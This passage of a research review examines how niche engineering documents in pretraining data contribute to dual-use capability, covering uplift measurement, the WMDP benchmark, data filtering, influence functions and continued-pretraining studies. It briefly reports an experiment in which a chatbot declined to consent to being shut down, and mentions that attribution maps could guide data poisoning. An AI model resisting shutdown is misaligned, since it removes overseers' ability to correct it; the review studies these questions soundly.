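# How niche engineering documents in pretraining data affect dual-use capability in language models

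## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this mostly in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by predicting the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents called the corpus. Besides news, forums and encyclopedias, a corpus contains niche engineering documentation, which is specialised technical text with few readers, such as equipment manuals, process engineering texts, standards and product documentation. Some of it concerns fields whose equipment or materials can cause mass harm. How much does this text add to a model's competence in those fields, and what do people with legitimate work there lose if developers remove it?

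A harmless example is a maintenance manual for a water pump, which gives the order for opening the valves, the temperature at which the shaft seal fails, and a table of symptoms and causes. During pretraining, software splits the manual into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of text, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more probable. The manual leaves only a small change in those numbers, mixed with the changes from every other document. If someone later asks the model why such a pump loses pressure after an hour, a good answer might come partly from this manual, or from a competitor's manual, a forum thread or a physics textbook. The question is what the model can do that it could not have done without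 the manual, which may well be nothing.

A dual-use capability is an ability that serves legitimate work and could also serve serious harm. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, class AI as a whole as dual-use, like gene editing and nuclear energy. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats a capability as neutral in itself and risky only through the intentions and actions of whoever uses it. A hazardous industrial domain is a field such as chemical processing, nuclear engineering or industrial control (the computers and controllers that run a plant). Knowledge of ordinary equipment, such as pumps, is also useful in a chemical plant. Most of the text in these hazardous fields is about running equipment safely, so a document's subject alone is a poor guide to its danger.

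Nobody has a good count of how much of this text models train on. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and, separately, 24 formats. The "Industrial" topic covers manufacturing, mining, agriculture, utilities and construction, and includes chemicals. The "Documentation" format covers technical writing for developers and experts, and is unusually strongly associated with software development. The pump manual might fall under either or neither, because engineering as a subject is classed as science and technology, datasheets as structured data, and troubleshooting guides as customer support. The material is also scattered. About 18,500 websites each supplied more than a thousand documents to the corpus, while 14.7 million supplied fewer, probably including sites like a small pump maker's.

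The mix of documents in pretraining data affects a model's general ability. When Wettig and colleagues changed the proportions of topics and formats to suit two common tests, a small model's average score across nine tests rose from 51.6% to 54.6%. None of the nine tested industrial knowledge, so the result is only a reason to take the question seriously.

### Contribution, uplift and loss

Discussions of hazardous training data tend to conflate how much a document adds to a model's capability, how much uplift the model gives a person, and how much legitimate users lose when the document is removed. Measuring each of these effects requires a separate comparison.

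A document's contribution is the difference between two models that are alike except that one trained on the document and the other did not. Write C for the corpus, d for the document or group of documents, M(C) for the model that results from training on C, and S for a score on some test of the hazardous domain. Then

contribution of d = S(M(C)) − S(M(C without d)).

The formula does not specify what replaces the missing text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with and without certain biology documents. They kept the total amount of training equal by making slightly more than one pass through the reduced corpus. Without a match of this kind, the models would differ in how long they were trained as well as in what they were trained on.

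Redundancy is a more awkward problem. If ten manuals give the same seal temperature, removing one may change nothing, while removing all ten may leave the model without the fact. The contributions of single documents therefore need not add up to the contribution of the whole class. It isn't obvious whether a single document matters more or less when the text is niche. A fact that appears in only one place has no substitute in the corpus, but a model may also fail to learn a fact that appears only once.

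Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Measuring it means comparing people who have access to a given model with a comparable group who do not. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that organisations use the term differently. A paper from the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK AI Safety Institute ties the word to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI, when it uses the word at all, has meant the change in a model's performance from one version to the next. OpenAI's usage compares models rather than people, so it leaves open whether anyone could do more than before.

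An uplift figure depends on the baseline, which is what people could do without the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of models, describes the usual control group as people with basic internet access and no AI. It also explains that AI is hard to exclude, because search engines now build it into their results and participants can use a commercial chatbot at home. Both would tend to make measured uplift too small. The baseline also depends on the person, since a novice with a search engine and a process engineer with a plant library differ in what they can do without the model. *Measuring skill-based uplift* therefore recommends that each study begin with an explicit account of the actor and their motives and resources.

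The loss to legitimate users is the difference in performance on legitimate work between the same two models used to measure the contribution. Pretraining data filtering removes chosen text from the corpus before training. Studies of filtering usually separate a target domain, the knowledge a filter is meant to remove, from a retained domain, the knowledge it should leave intact, and then look for damage in the retained domain. With dual-use knowledge, this undercounts the loss because some legitimate users work in the target domain. If a safety engineer at a chemical plant gets worse answers about reactor pressure, the study may record that loss as evidence that the filter works. Measuring the loss fully would require testing the models on harmless questions from the target domain and checking whether the engineer can easily get the same information from a manual.

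An example with invented numbers shows how much these quantities can differ. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 pump questions correctly, and an otherwise identical model trained without the manual answers 60. The manual's contribution is ten points. Experienced technicians who have the manual get 95 right with either model or with none, so their uplift is zero. Apprentices without the manual get 30 right alone, 65 with the first model and 58 with the second. Their uplift from the first model is 35 points, of which seven are due to the manual. To find those seven points, a researcher needs both models and three groups of people. No known study has done this for documents from a hazardous industrial domain.

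### Three routes from a document to an answer

Pretraining on the document changes the model's weights, and the model can later draw on the document without seeing it again. What a model can recall this way is usually called "knowledge in the weights."

Later training also changes the weights. A company can take a finished model and continue next-token training on documents from its own field (continued pretraining), or fine-tune the model on example questions and answers. The original developer need not be involved. Anyone can download, run and change the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so someone with the documents and the computing power can put back what the developer left out.

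Retrieval gives a model information without changing its weights. A search tool or the user supplies a document with the question, and the model works from that text. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of biology papers. Models whose developers had filtered such material out of the pretraining data still performed well when given the relevant abstract, because filtering had removed recall but not reading comprehension.

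Public availability matters to the argument because a web corpus consists largely of pages that were public when a crawler fetched them. If a manual can still be found by searching, removing it from pretraining does not stop a person, or a model with a search tool, from finding it. O'Brien and colleagues infer that where a search tool can find the harmful text, the model probably adds little uplift, since people could use the same tool themselves. That seems right for someone who knows what to look for and can understand the results. It is less convincing for a novice, who may not know which terms to search for, or for facts scattered in fragments across many obscure sites, some of which have since gone offline. A model that has learned the fragments might provide something that a search would not.

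Web crawls mostly miss documents that were never public, such as a plant's internal procedures or a standard sold only to subscribers. These documents are more likely to reach a model because their owner later trains it on them or connects it to a private library. Filtering a web corpus does not affect either route.

### Recalling, reasoning and doing

Even a clean measure of contribution depends on which ability is tested. Stating the temperature at which a pump's seal fails takes recall. Working out from a noise, a pressure reading and the pump's age that the seal is about to fail takes reasoning over several facts. Replacing the seal is physical work that takes tools, parts and a feel for when a bolt is tight enough. A manual may help with all three, but a researcher who tests only recall will miss any effect on the other two. Most experiments on training data test recall because it is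 easy to score.

The test that recurs most often is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI convened the academics and technical consultants who wrote it, at a cost of more than $200,000. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. (The first release had 4,157, the count given in the Center for AI Safety's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*.) At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Each question has four answers to choose from, so blind guessing scores 25% on average.

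WMDP is a proxy by design. A public list of dangerous questions and answers would itself help attackers, so Li and colleagues collected questions about knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of the hazardous kind, then removed whatever experts flagged as sensitive. To check the proxy, they tested a model on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Its accuracy on these was close to its accuracy on the public biology questions, both before and after they suppressed its knowledge of the field. This is decent evidence that the proxy works for biology, though it comes from a single model.

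The support does not extend to industry. WMDP has no section on nuclear engineering or industrial control, and it lists capabilities for attacking power grids among the hazards its questions deliberately omit. Chemistry, the smallest of its three sections, is the closest to process engineering, but its questions focus on weapons and explosives rather than on running a plant. Li and colleagues also chose not to remove chemical knowledge from their models because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

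A low score on WMDP is more informative than a high one. Li and colleagues reason that a model that lacks the component facts probably cannot help much with the whole task, but one that has them may still be unable to combine them into a working sequence of steps. O'Brien and colleagues add that the biology part tests factual knowledge, while real capability might also require interpreting images or using tools over many steps.

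It is also possible to score well above chance on these questions without knowing the subject. In their filtering study, O'Brien and colleagues found that a program that knows no biology and always picks the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. If a model knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest at random, its expected score would be k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 46% would suggest that it knew 28% of the material. Language models find such shortcuts too. Three open-weight models scored between 50% and 55% when given only the answer choices.

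O'Brien and colleagues then set aside the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly in this blind condition, which left 868. Their own model, trained on unfiltered text, scored 52.8% on the full biology part and 43.2% on the remainder. By the same formula, its apparent knowledge drops from 37% to 24%. They also prepared a version that shows no answer choices and compares how probable the model finds each answer separately. Questions that a model can answer without the relevant knowledge mostly dilute the measured contribution of documents. The model can still answer them after the documents are removed, so the full test can understate the effect of removal.

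### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the experiments concern biology, medicine or commercial products. O'Brien and colleagues removed biology text, while *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) targets medicine and tries to preserve the neighbouring field of biology. These results may not carry over unchanged to industrial knowledge. The biology documents used to define WMDP's hazardous topics are research papers, with a technical vocabulary that rarely appears elsewhere. Industrial knowledge is spread over manuals, datasheets, standards and forum posts, and words like "valve" and "pressure" occur in thousands of harmless pages. Industrial text could therefore be harder to filter out cleanly, and a model could pick up much of the same knowledge from other sources. Each result needs its own argument for why it would apply to industrial text. *Principles and Guidelines*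 recommends similar caution with human trials, whose findings may not hold for another model, task or group of users.

The closest evidence comes from several sources. Researchers trace a model's answers back to the training documents that made them more likely. They also add technical documents to a model's training data, or remove documents from it, and measure which abilities improve or disappear. They test finished models on industrial questions and tasks. Investigators report on incidents in which people used AI. In trials, people attempt hazardous technical work with and without a model's help.

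## Tracing model answers back to training documents

Training a second model without a document is the exact way to measure that document's contribution. A modern corpus can hold more than a billion documents, so repeating this for each one is impractical. Training-data attribution methods require less computation, and estimate from a finished model which training documents made a given output more or less likely. An earlier, simpler approach was to count documents.

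### Counting documents about rare facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model answers trivia questions better when its corpus contains more documents about them. For a question about the city where Dante was born, their software counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence. They ran it over 2.1 terabytes of text and compared the counts with the accuracy of several families of models. The largest model with a public corpus, the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, answered about 25% of questions correctly when the corpus held around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when it held 10,000.

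The counts are rough. Kandpal and colleagues read one matched document for each of 300 questions and found that a third contained the answer, another 27% contained something relevant, and the rest were no help.

A correlation like this could arise even if the documents did not cause the correct answers. Questions about obscure subjects might be harder. A frequently mentioned city is also a good guess for a model that never learned the fact. Subjects with many matching documents also tend to have many related documents that the count leaves out, and those might have helped the model instead. Kandpal and colleagues checked the first possibility with human annotators who could read the background text. The annotators did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so those questions were not harder in general.

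The researchers then tested whether having more relevant documents causes higher accuracy. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus, picked 100 questions at each level of document frequency, deleted all the documents relevant to those questions and trained again. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that had started with many relevant documents and hardly at all on questions that had started with few. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, so some of the fall may reflect a slightly weaker model. The result is still decent evidence of cause for common facts. It is very weak evidence for rare facts, because the first model already got most of those questions wrong. The facts in a niche manual are probably rare in this sense.

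These numbers are also old. Larger models recalled rare facts better within the BLOOM family, and current models are far stronger than BLOOM, so ten documents may now be plenty. The finding about retrieval probably still holds. When Kandpal and colleagues gave a model the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, it no longer did worse on rare facts than on common ones.

Later retraining studies support a causal link between training documents and model answers, but suggest it is more complicated. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these studies. Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) and Cohen and colleagues (2026) found that removing or anonymising mentions of people and places before training suppresses the learning of facts about them. Nadkarni's team also found that documents mentioning both halves of a fact do not fully explain whether a model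 learns it. Christoph and colleagues (2025) found that models recalled some facts even though the researchers' search matched no text containing both halves. They attributed this to lucky guesses about likely answers and to transfer from related facts.

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a retraining test with a small model and English Wikipedia. They selected 3,221 facts linking two names that appeared together at least ten times, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They then removed every sentence containing both names, and every sentence containing only one of them if that name was fairly uncommon. The retrained model missed 261 of the facts the first model had answered correctly, or roughly 40%, but gained about 160 others, so accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Some gains came from the removal of competing answers. With "Warsaw" gone from the corpus, for example, the model was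 less likely to give it as the capital of the Czech Republic. The net change in accuracy can therefore greatly understate how a set of documents affects a model's answers.

### How an influence function works

An influence function, a technique from statistics, estimates how an output would change if one training document had slightly more or less weight. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) was the first paper to apply the technique to language models with tens of billions of parameters.

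Suppose the corpus has N documents, z₁ to z_N. Let θ stand for the full list of the model's weights. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with weights θ predicts document z, and it is low when the model gives the correct tokens high probability. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss,

J(θ) = (1/N) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(z_N, θ)].

Call those weights θ\*.

**Reweight one document.** Give the manual, m, a little extra weight ε, and let θ\*(ε) be the weights that minimise

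J(θ) + ε L(m, θ).

Setting ε to zero gives the original model. Setting it to 1/N is like adding a second copy of the manual, and setting it to −1/N is like deleting the manual.

**Approximate the change in the weights.** At a minimum, the slope is zero in every direction. Write ∇ for the gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives how fast a quantity rises as that weight rises. Then

∇J(θ\*(ε)) + ε ∇L(m, θ\*(ε)) = 0.

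Differentiating this with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H (dθ\*/dε) + ∇L(m, θ\*) = 0, so dθ\*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(m, θ\*).

dθ\*/dε is the rate at which the best weights change as the manual's weighting increases. H is the Hessian, a square table of the second derivatives of J at θ\*. Each entry is the rate at which the slope of J along one weight changes as another weight changes. H⁻¹ is the inverse of H.

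**Turn that into a change in the output.** Let f(θ) be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular answer to a particular question. By the chain rule,

f(θ\*(ε)) − f(θ\*) ≈ −ε ∇f(θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(m, θ\*).

The raised T means multiplying the two lists on either side entry by entry and adding up the results. Dividing the right-hand side by ε gives the manual's influence on the answer. A positive influence means extra weight on the manual would make the answer more likely.

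In an example with invented numbers, a model has two weights and 100 training documents. The gradient of the manual's loss is (−4, −1), so raising either weight would improve the model's predictions of the manual. The gradient of the answer's log-probability is (0.5, 2). The Hessian has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so applying its inverse divides the first entry by 2 and the second by 0.5, which turns (−4, −1) into (−2, −2). The dot product with (0.5, 2) is −5, and the minus sign in the formula makes the influence +5. Deleting the manual means ε = −0.01, so the log-probability falls by about 0.05. If the answer's probability was 60%, it would fall to about 57%.

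The Hessian can change which document ranks highest. For example, a forum thread with gradient (−10, 0) would score 5 without the Hessian, and the manual would score 4. With the Hessian, the thread scores 2.5 and the manual 5. The thread has a large gradient for the first weight, but the loss curves steeply along that weight, so changing it would quickly raise the loss on the other documents.

The Hessian of a real model is too large to compute in full. It has one entry for every pair of weights, so a model with 7 billion weights would need about 49 billion billion entries, and inverting it would be harder still. It may also have no usable inverse, because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum and many settings of the weights may fit the corpus equally well.

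Grosse and colleagues therefore used an approximation called EK-FAC. It replaces the Hessian with a related table that always has an inverse once a small constant is added to its diagonal. It also treats the network's layers as independent and builds each layer's table from two much smaller ones. They applied it only to the feed-forward layers and left out the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another.

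With these changes, the score estimates how the finished model would shift if it fitted the manual slightly better or worse while staying close to its present weights and outputs. It no longer estimates what would have happened if the model had been retrained from scratch without the manual. Grosse and colleagues expect such a score to miss cases where a document changed the course of training, for example by helping a new internal mechanism form.

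Redundancy is also a problem for influence scores. Each score describes the effect of a small change in one document's weight, so when ten manuals repeat the same fact, the sum of their scores may not match the effect of deleting all ten.

### Which parts of a document matter

Grosse and colleagues used their method on models of up to 52 billion parameters. A few passages had very large scores, but the influence on a typical answer was spread over many, which suggests that models do not usually answer from a handful of memorised passages. The method can also divide a document's score among its tokens, and sometimes a single phrase or sentence accounts for most of the score. Researchers who later filtered individual tokens out of training data drew on attribution work.

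Larger models seemed to draw on more abstract similarities. In one test, a chatbot declined to consent to being shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top passages only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", and one was about Anglican churches in colonial America. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a novel in which a ship's computer does not want its crew to leave. If engineering text works the same way, a large model could answer a question about one pump with help from text about quite different machines. That would make the contribution of any one class of manuals smaller and harder to isolate.

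A passage had a noticeable influence only when the words related to the question came before the words related to the answer. When Grosse and colleagues reversed the order, the influence fell almost to zero. A troubleshooting table that runs from symptom to cause might therefore help a model name the cause of a symptom, but help much less with naming the symptoms of a cause. Nobody appears to have tested this on manuals. Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the corpus, so they probably missed passages with higher influence scores than the ones they found.

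### Facts and procedures

A manual contains facts, such as the temperature at which a seal fails, and procedures, such as how to work out why pressure is falling. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) found that models seem to draw on documents differently for facts than for procedures.

Ruis and colleagues studied two models from the AI company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics problems involving two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line between two points, and linear equations. The researchers then used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on each answer. They used a sample because ranking a whole corpus for a single question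 takes about as much computing as pretraining.

For each question, the researchers searched the 500 most influential documents (the top 0.01%) for the answer. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, compared with 7.4% and 0% of the reasoning questions. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, documents elsewhere in the sample contained steps of the solution but apparently had little influence on the models' answers, so gaps in the sample do not fully explain the low reasoning figures.

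The documents that influenced reasoning answers often showed how to do the calculation. Documents explaining the method in code or equations ranked among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that strongly influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the others, whereas most factual questions had their own sets of influential documents. On average, individual documents had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones.

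Removing manuals would plausibly take away specific facts but leave general diagnostic methods, such as ruling out causes one at a time, mostly intact, because a model can learn those methods from harmless text. But many procedures in a manual are fixed sequences for one machine, and nobody could derive their order from general principles. They differ from the formula for a slope, which appears in countless textbooks and programs and applies in the same way to any pair of points. A model may have to recall such a sequence much as it recalls a date, in which case the factual results are the better guide to the effect of removing manuals. Ruis and colleagues did not test such procedures, and they say that other forms of reasoning need separate study.

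A random sample of the pretraining data can miss niche text. Ruis and colleagues think the larger model's 30% is lower because its factual questions were more obscure. One was about when the Beinecke Library opened. If only a few documents in the full corpus give that date, the sample may contain none of them. This could also distort the reasoning results, since the models might depend on rare documents that were not in the sample. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the documents they did find were clearly relevant and because questions that only looked like reasoning did not produce the same pattern. Their argument is convincing for simple arithmetic, but the concern would be stronger for specialised engineering problems, where relevant text is scarce.

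Their ranking also does not account for the later training that turned each model into an assistant. If a company had added its own manuals through continued pretraining, a ranking of the original corpus would not include them.

### A map by topic and format

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, came closer to engineering documents by scoring whole categories of text. They sorted the corpus of an open model, OLMo3-7B, into 576 groups by combining the 24 topics and 24 formats that Wettig and colleagues had devised. They aimed to draw 10,000 documents from each group, but a few groups were too small, so the total was 5.68 million. They then estimated each document's influence on four tests and averaged the scores within each group, because they considered scores for single documents too noisy to interpret alone.

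The estimates came from TrackStar, a method related to influence functions that compresses the gradients and scales them so that documents with unusually large gradients do not dominate. Two of the four tests cover social topics and two cover science. SocialIQA uses questions about how people are likely to feel or act in everyday situations, while the social sciences part of MMLU, a large exam-style test, measures knowledge. ARC-Challenge tests reasoning with school science questions, and the STEM part of MMLU tests knowledge of science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

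"Documentation" was the most helpful format for three of the four tests and the second most helpful for the fourth, SocialIQA. The "Industrial" topic was also clearly positive for the same three tests. This initially appears to be the best evidence so far that technical documents build technical competence. To check the scores, Matlin and colleagues used unlearning, which is further training that makes a model worse at predicting chosen documents. According to HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the data page for the study, they made the model forget the 200 most influential documents in a topic and compared the damage with that from forgetting 1,000 random documents in the same topic. They repeated this three times for each of the 24 topics.

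| Test | Influence of the "Documentation" format, in standard deviations above the average group | Extra accuracy lost by forgetting the influential documents, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | +0.44 | +1.60 (1.3 to 2.2) |
| MMLU Social Sciences | +2.40 | +0.17 (−0.18 to 0.42) |
| MMLU STEM | +2.29 | +0.20 (−0.03 to 0.55) |
| ARC-Challenge | +1.97 | −0.26 (−0.43 to −0.09) |

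The check worked well for social reasoning, but for science the effect was weak or reversed. On ARC-Challenge, forgetting the supposedly influential documents hurt performance slightly less than forgetting random ones. The scores therefore have the least support on the tests that seemed to depend most on documentation. Scientific knowledge may be repeated across so many documents that forgetting 200 makes little difference, or the scores may have picked out the wrong documents. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also selected documents by topic, not format, so it did not directly test whether documentation matters.

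There are other reasons to be cautious about the documentation result. The format scored slightly higher for social science than for STEM, which is odd if the score reflects technical content. Matlin and colleagues suggest that documentation contains more direct factual statements. It may also resemble exam questions in style. Because they sampled the groups almost equally, the scores describe the average document in each group and don't account for how common such documents are in the corpus. When they repeated the work on two other open models, they again found the unlearning effect for social reasoning, but which groups were helpful changed with the corpus.

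In a later position paper, *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) note that unlearning can damage related knowledge, and that knowledge a model seems to have forgotten can return after training on unrelated facts. They recommend using unlearning only for screening and relying on further training runs to see how changes in the data affect a model.

### Whether the scores find the right documents

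Two studies from late 2026 tested attribution in settings where the researchers already knew which documents mattered. Both suggest that influence scores are informative but cannot reliably trace individual facts.

The first is from October. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an existing model further on invented facts. These were either functions that always return the same value or rules for sorting objects into queues. Because the facts existed nowhere else, the model could only have learned them from the documents the researchers wrote. If N documents taught a fact, an attribution method should rank those documents in its top N.

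A widely used method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents for the invented functions when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each fact had 50 differently worded documents. EK-FAC fell less, from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that looked like the question reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. On the sorting rules, no gradient-based method found more than about a third of the right documents. An ordinary keyword search did well throughout, though each invented fact came with distinctive words that made the right documents easy to find.

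Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to two causes. First, a document's score averages over all its tokens, though only a few of them state the fact. Second, the usual loss scales each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives the correct token. A token predicted with 98% confidence therefore has its gradient multiplied by 0.02. The better a model has learned a fact, the harder it is to trace the fact to its source, and a model is likely to have learned a fact well if many manuals repeat it.

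Removing that factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. In one example, changing the loss alone moved a relevant document from rank 1,499 out of 1,500 to rank 12. Yu and colleagues also tested the corrected loss on a separate set of real facts by deleting the top-ranked documents and retraining. With TRAK, accuracy fell by 40%, compared with 8% under the older scoring. These improvements are large, but the tests used short additional training runs and one-token answers, and it is not yet known whether the corrections work as well for full pretraining.

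In the second study, from November, Sindlinger and colleagues did train their models from scratch. They looked only at facts that a model learned from the full corpus but failed to learn when the supporting sentences were removed, so those sentences clearly mattered as a group. They then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each fact contained both names in the fact. The highest shares were 35% for one corpus and 26% for Wikipedia. Results were better for grammar, with up to 86% of the top sentences for one construction being examples of it.

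Most of the other highly ranked sentences for a fact had some connection to it. With EK-FAC's simpler predecessor on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences contained only one of the two names. Many were fragments, such as a dateline naming a city. These may not all be errors, because a model can learn from isolated mentions which answers are likely. But anyone who read such a ranking as a list of the documents that taught the fact would be wrong about most of them. The models were small and trained on at most a few billion tokens, and Sindlinger and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

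TrackStar performed best of the three methods tested on facts. Matlin and colleagues used it for their map, so the weak results for science are not obviously due to a poor choice of method. They averaged thousands of scores, which should cancel out random errors but would not remove a bias that affects a whole group, such as one that favours very short texts.

A related family of methods follows training step by step, so it does not need to assume that the model has reached a minimum. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, compared these methods' estimates with the results of retraining with one example left out of one step. They found that existing versions assumed a simpler training algorithm than the one developers use. Correcting this raised the correlation with the true effects from 0.37 to 0.73 in one test with a small language model.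 Errors still grew with the number of steps between the example and the end of training. Pretraining is very long, so documents from its early stages would be the hardest to assess.

Even a ranking that contains useful information can be a poor guide to what to delete. Matlin and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Coalson and colleagues, who traced toxic language in a small model back to its training documents. Deleting the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Deleting half the corpus reduced it by 33% but noticeably damaged the model's general ability. Suppressing particular tokens during training worked much better, because the document scores had mixed toxic passages with common words and harmless text.

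### Hazardous industrial knowledge

No known public study, including those above, has traced competence in a hazardous industrial domain to particular documents. AI developers could have done so privately, since they have access to their own corpora. Matlin and colleagues warn that maps linking abilities to training data can help with safety audits but could also guide data poisoning or help someone concentrate harmful skills in a model.

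The closest public result is the positive score for industrial topics and documentation in OLMo3-7B. That score is based on tests of school science and general academic knowledge, which a model could learn from many other kinds of text. Industrial documents also have the features that caused problems in the controlled tests. Manuals for similar equipment repeat the same facts in different words, and many share a template, so irrelevant ones look much like relevant ones. A low influence score for such a document would be weak evidence that it contributed nothing.

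## Adding engineering documents to a model's training

Attribution methods estimate after the fact how a document affected a model. Continued pretraining lets researchers test this more directly by training a finished model on extra documents from one field, or even one product, and measuring what changes. The published engineering examples come from ordinary commercial and industrial work, such as technical support, chip design and 3D printing.

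In the symbols of the contribution formula, if M(C, then d) is the model M(C) after further training on documents d, then

gain from d = S(M(C, then d)) − S(M(C)).

Both models start from the same weights and answer the same questions, so apart from random variation, any difference in score must come from the further training. The comparison is therefore causal evidence about the documents as a set.

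The further training usually includes more than the documents. Developers often mix in general text so that the model forgets less, and add sample questions and answers so that it learns to use what it has read. Practice with the question-and-answer format might raise the model's score even if the documents taught it nothing. A good control would be a second copy of the model, trained for just as long on unrelated text in the same formats. None of the engineering studies described here reports such a control.

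### Hitachi's software manuals

*Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?* (Tsunokake, Koreeda and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model on documents about a single product, JP1, which is Hitachi's software for managing a business's computer systems. JP1 has its own vocabulary, including a special meaning for "job". The researchers, who work at Hitachi, collected 193 Japanese documents with 18.3 million tokens. Manuals made up 105 of the documents and 14.3 million of the tokens, and most of the rest were release notes. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters, on these documents and some general Japanese text. They then fine-tuned it on about 12,000 questions and answers that GPT-4 had written from the manuals.

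The main test used ten real customer questions that the service desk had found too hard and passed on to JP1 experts. The questions are confidential, but the researchers made up a similar example, in which the customer needs a single command that shows how many jobs finished normally the day before. One passage in the manuals describes a command that prints a performance report, and another explains a counter in that report. To answer, a model has to recall both facts, work out that together they solve the problem, and write a clear reply.

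Tsunokake and colleagues separated these three steps by doing some of the work for the model. They asked each question in three ways:

- **Question only.** The model has to recall the facts, reason over them and compose the answer.
- **Question and relevant passages.** The researchers supply the right extracts from the manuals, so the model only has to reason and compose.
- **Question and conclusions.** The researchers also supply what follows from the facts, so the model only has to compose.

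If a model does better when given the passages than when given the question alone, some of its failures were in recall. If it improves further when given the conclusions, some were in reasoning. Any remaining failures come from composing the answer.

Each model answered every question ten times, which gave 100 answers per condition. A language model then marked the answers against checklists based on interviews with an expert. In a preliminary check of 100 answers, its marks differed from the expert's on three.

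Given only the question, the trained model did as well as the original model did with the right passages. Further training had therefore fixed the recall problem, or at least helped as much as supplying the passages. But only 39% of the trained model's answers succeeded. Its success rate rose considerably when the researchers supplied the conclusions but remained well below 100%, so it had trouble with both reasoning and composing. GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, succeeded more than 90% of the time when it had the conclusions, so its main difficulties were recall and reasoning.

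Some of the expertise was apparently not in the manuals. In a pilot, GPT-4 answered seven of the ten questions correctly when given the factual conclusions. The other three also required an expert's way of thinking about the problem, including what to emphasise and how to explain it. The researchers had to write this guidance themselves and add it to the conclusions.

JP1 experts also reviewed one answer from each system to 20 questions, including the original ten. They judged 10 of the trained model's answers useful, compared with 7 from the original model, 7 from the original model with retrieval, and 8 from GPT-4o. No system produced an answer that an expert would have sent unchanged, and 9 of the trained model's 10 useful answers contained misinformation. The automatic marking checked only whether the required information was present, so it would have missed such errors, and the 39% figure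 may be too high.

A lead of three questions out of 20 is also weak evidence. If two equally good models scored differently on only three questions, one model would get all three right by chance a quarter of the time.

The most likely reason retrieval didn't help is that the search often failed to find the right passages, since the original model matched the trained one when the researchers chose the passages by hand. If so, a better search tool might have let the original model perform as well as the trained one.

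When Tsunokake and colleagues left the general Japanese text out of the training data, the model memorised the JP1 facts slightly better but became worse at composing answers, even when it was given the conclusions.

### Chip design at Nvidia

An older project, *ChipNeMo* (Liu, Ene and colleagues, 2023), found bigger gains. It continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 2 models on 23.1 billion tokens of internal data from the chip company Nvidia, over a thousand times as much text as Hitachi used. About half was source code for chip designs and only about a fifth was documentation, so the results don't isolate the effect of manuals. The additional training used less than 1.5% as much computing as the original pretraining.

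The team wrote multiple-choice tests on several parts of the work. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the further training, along with results on MMLU, the general exam-style test.

| Test | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's own designs | 41.1 → 57.5 | 43.6 → 67.9 | 52.3 → 76.6 |
| Scripts for design tools | 42.0 → 49.3 | 49.6 → 56.3 | 64.9 → 73.9 |
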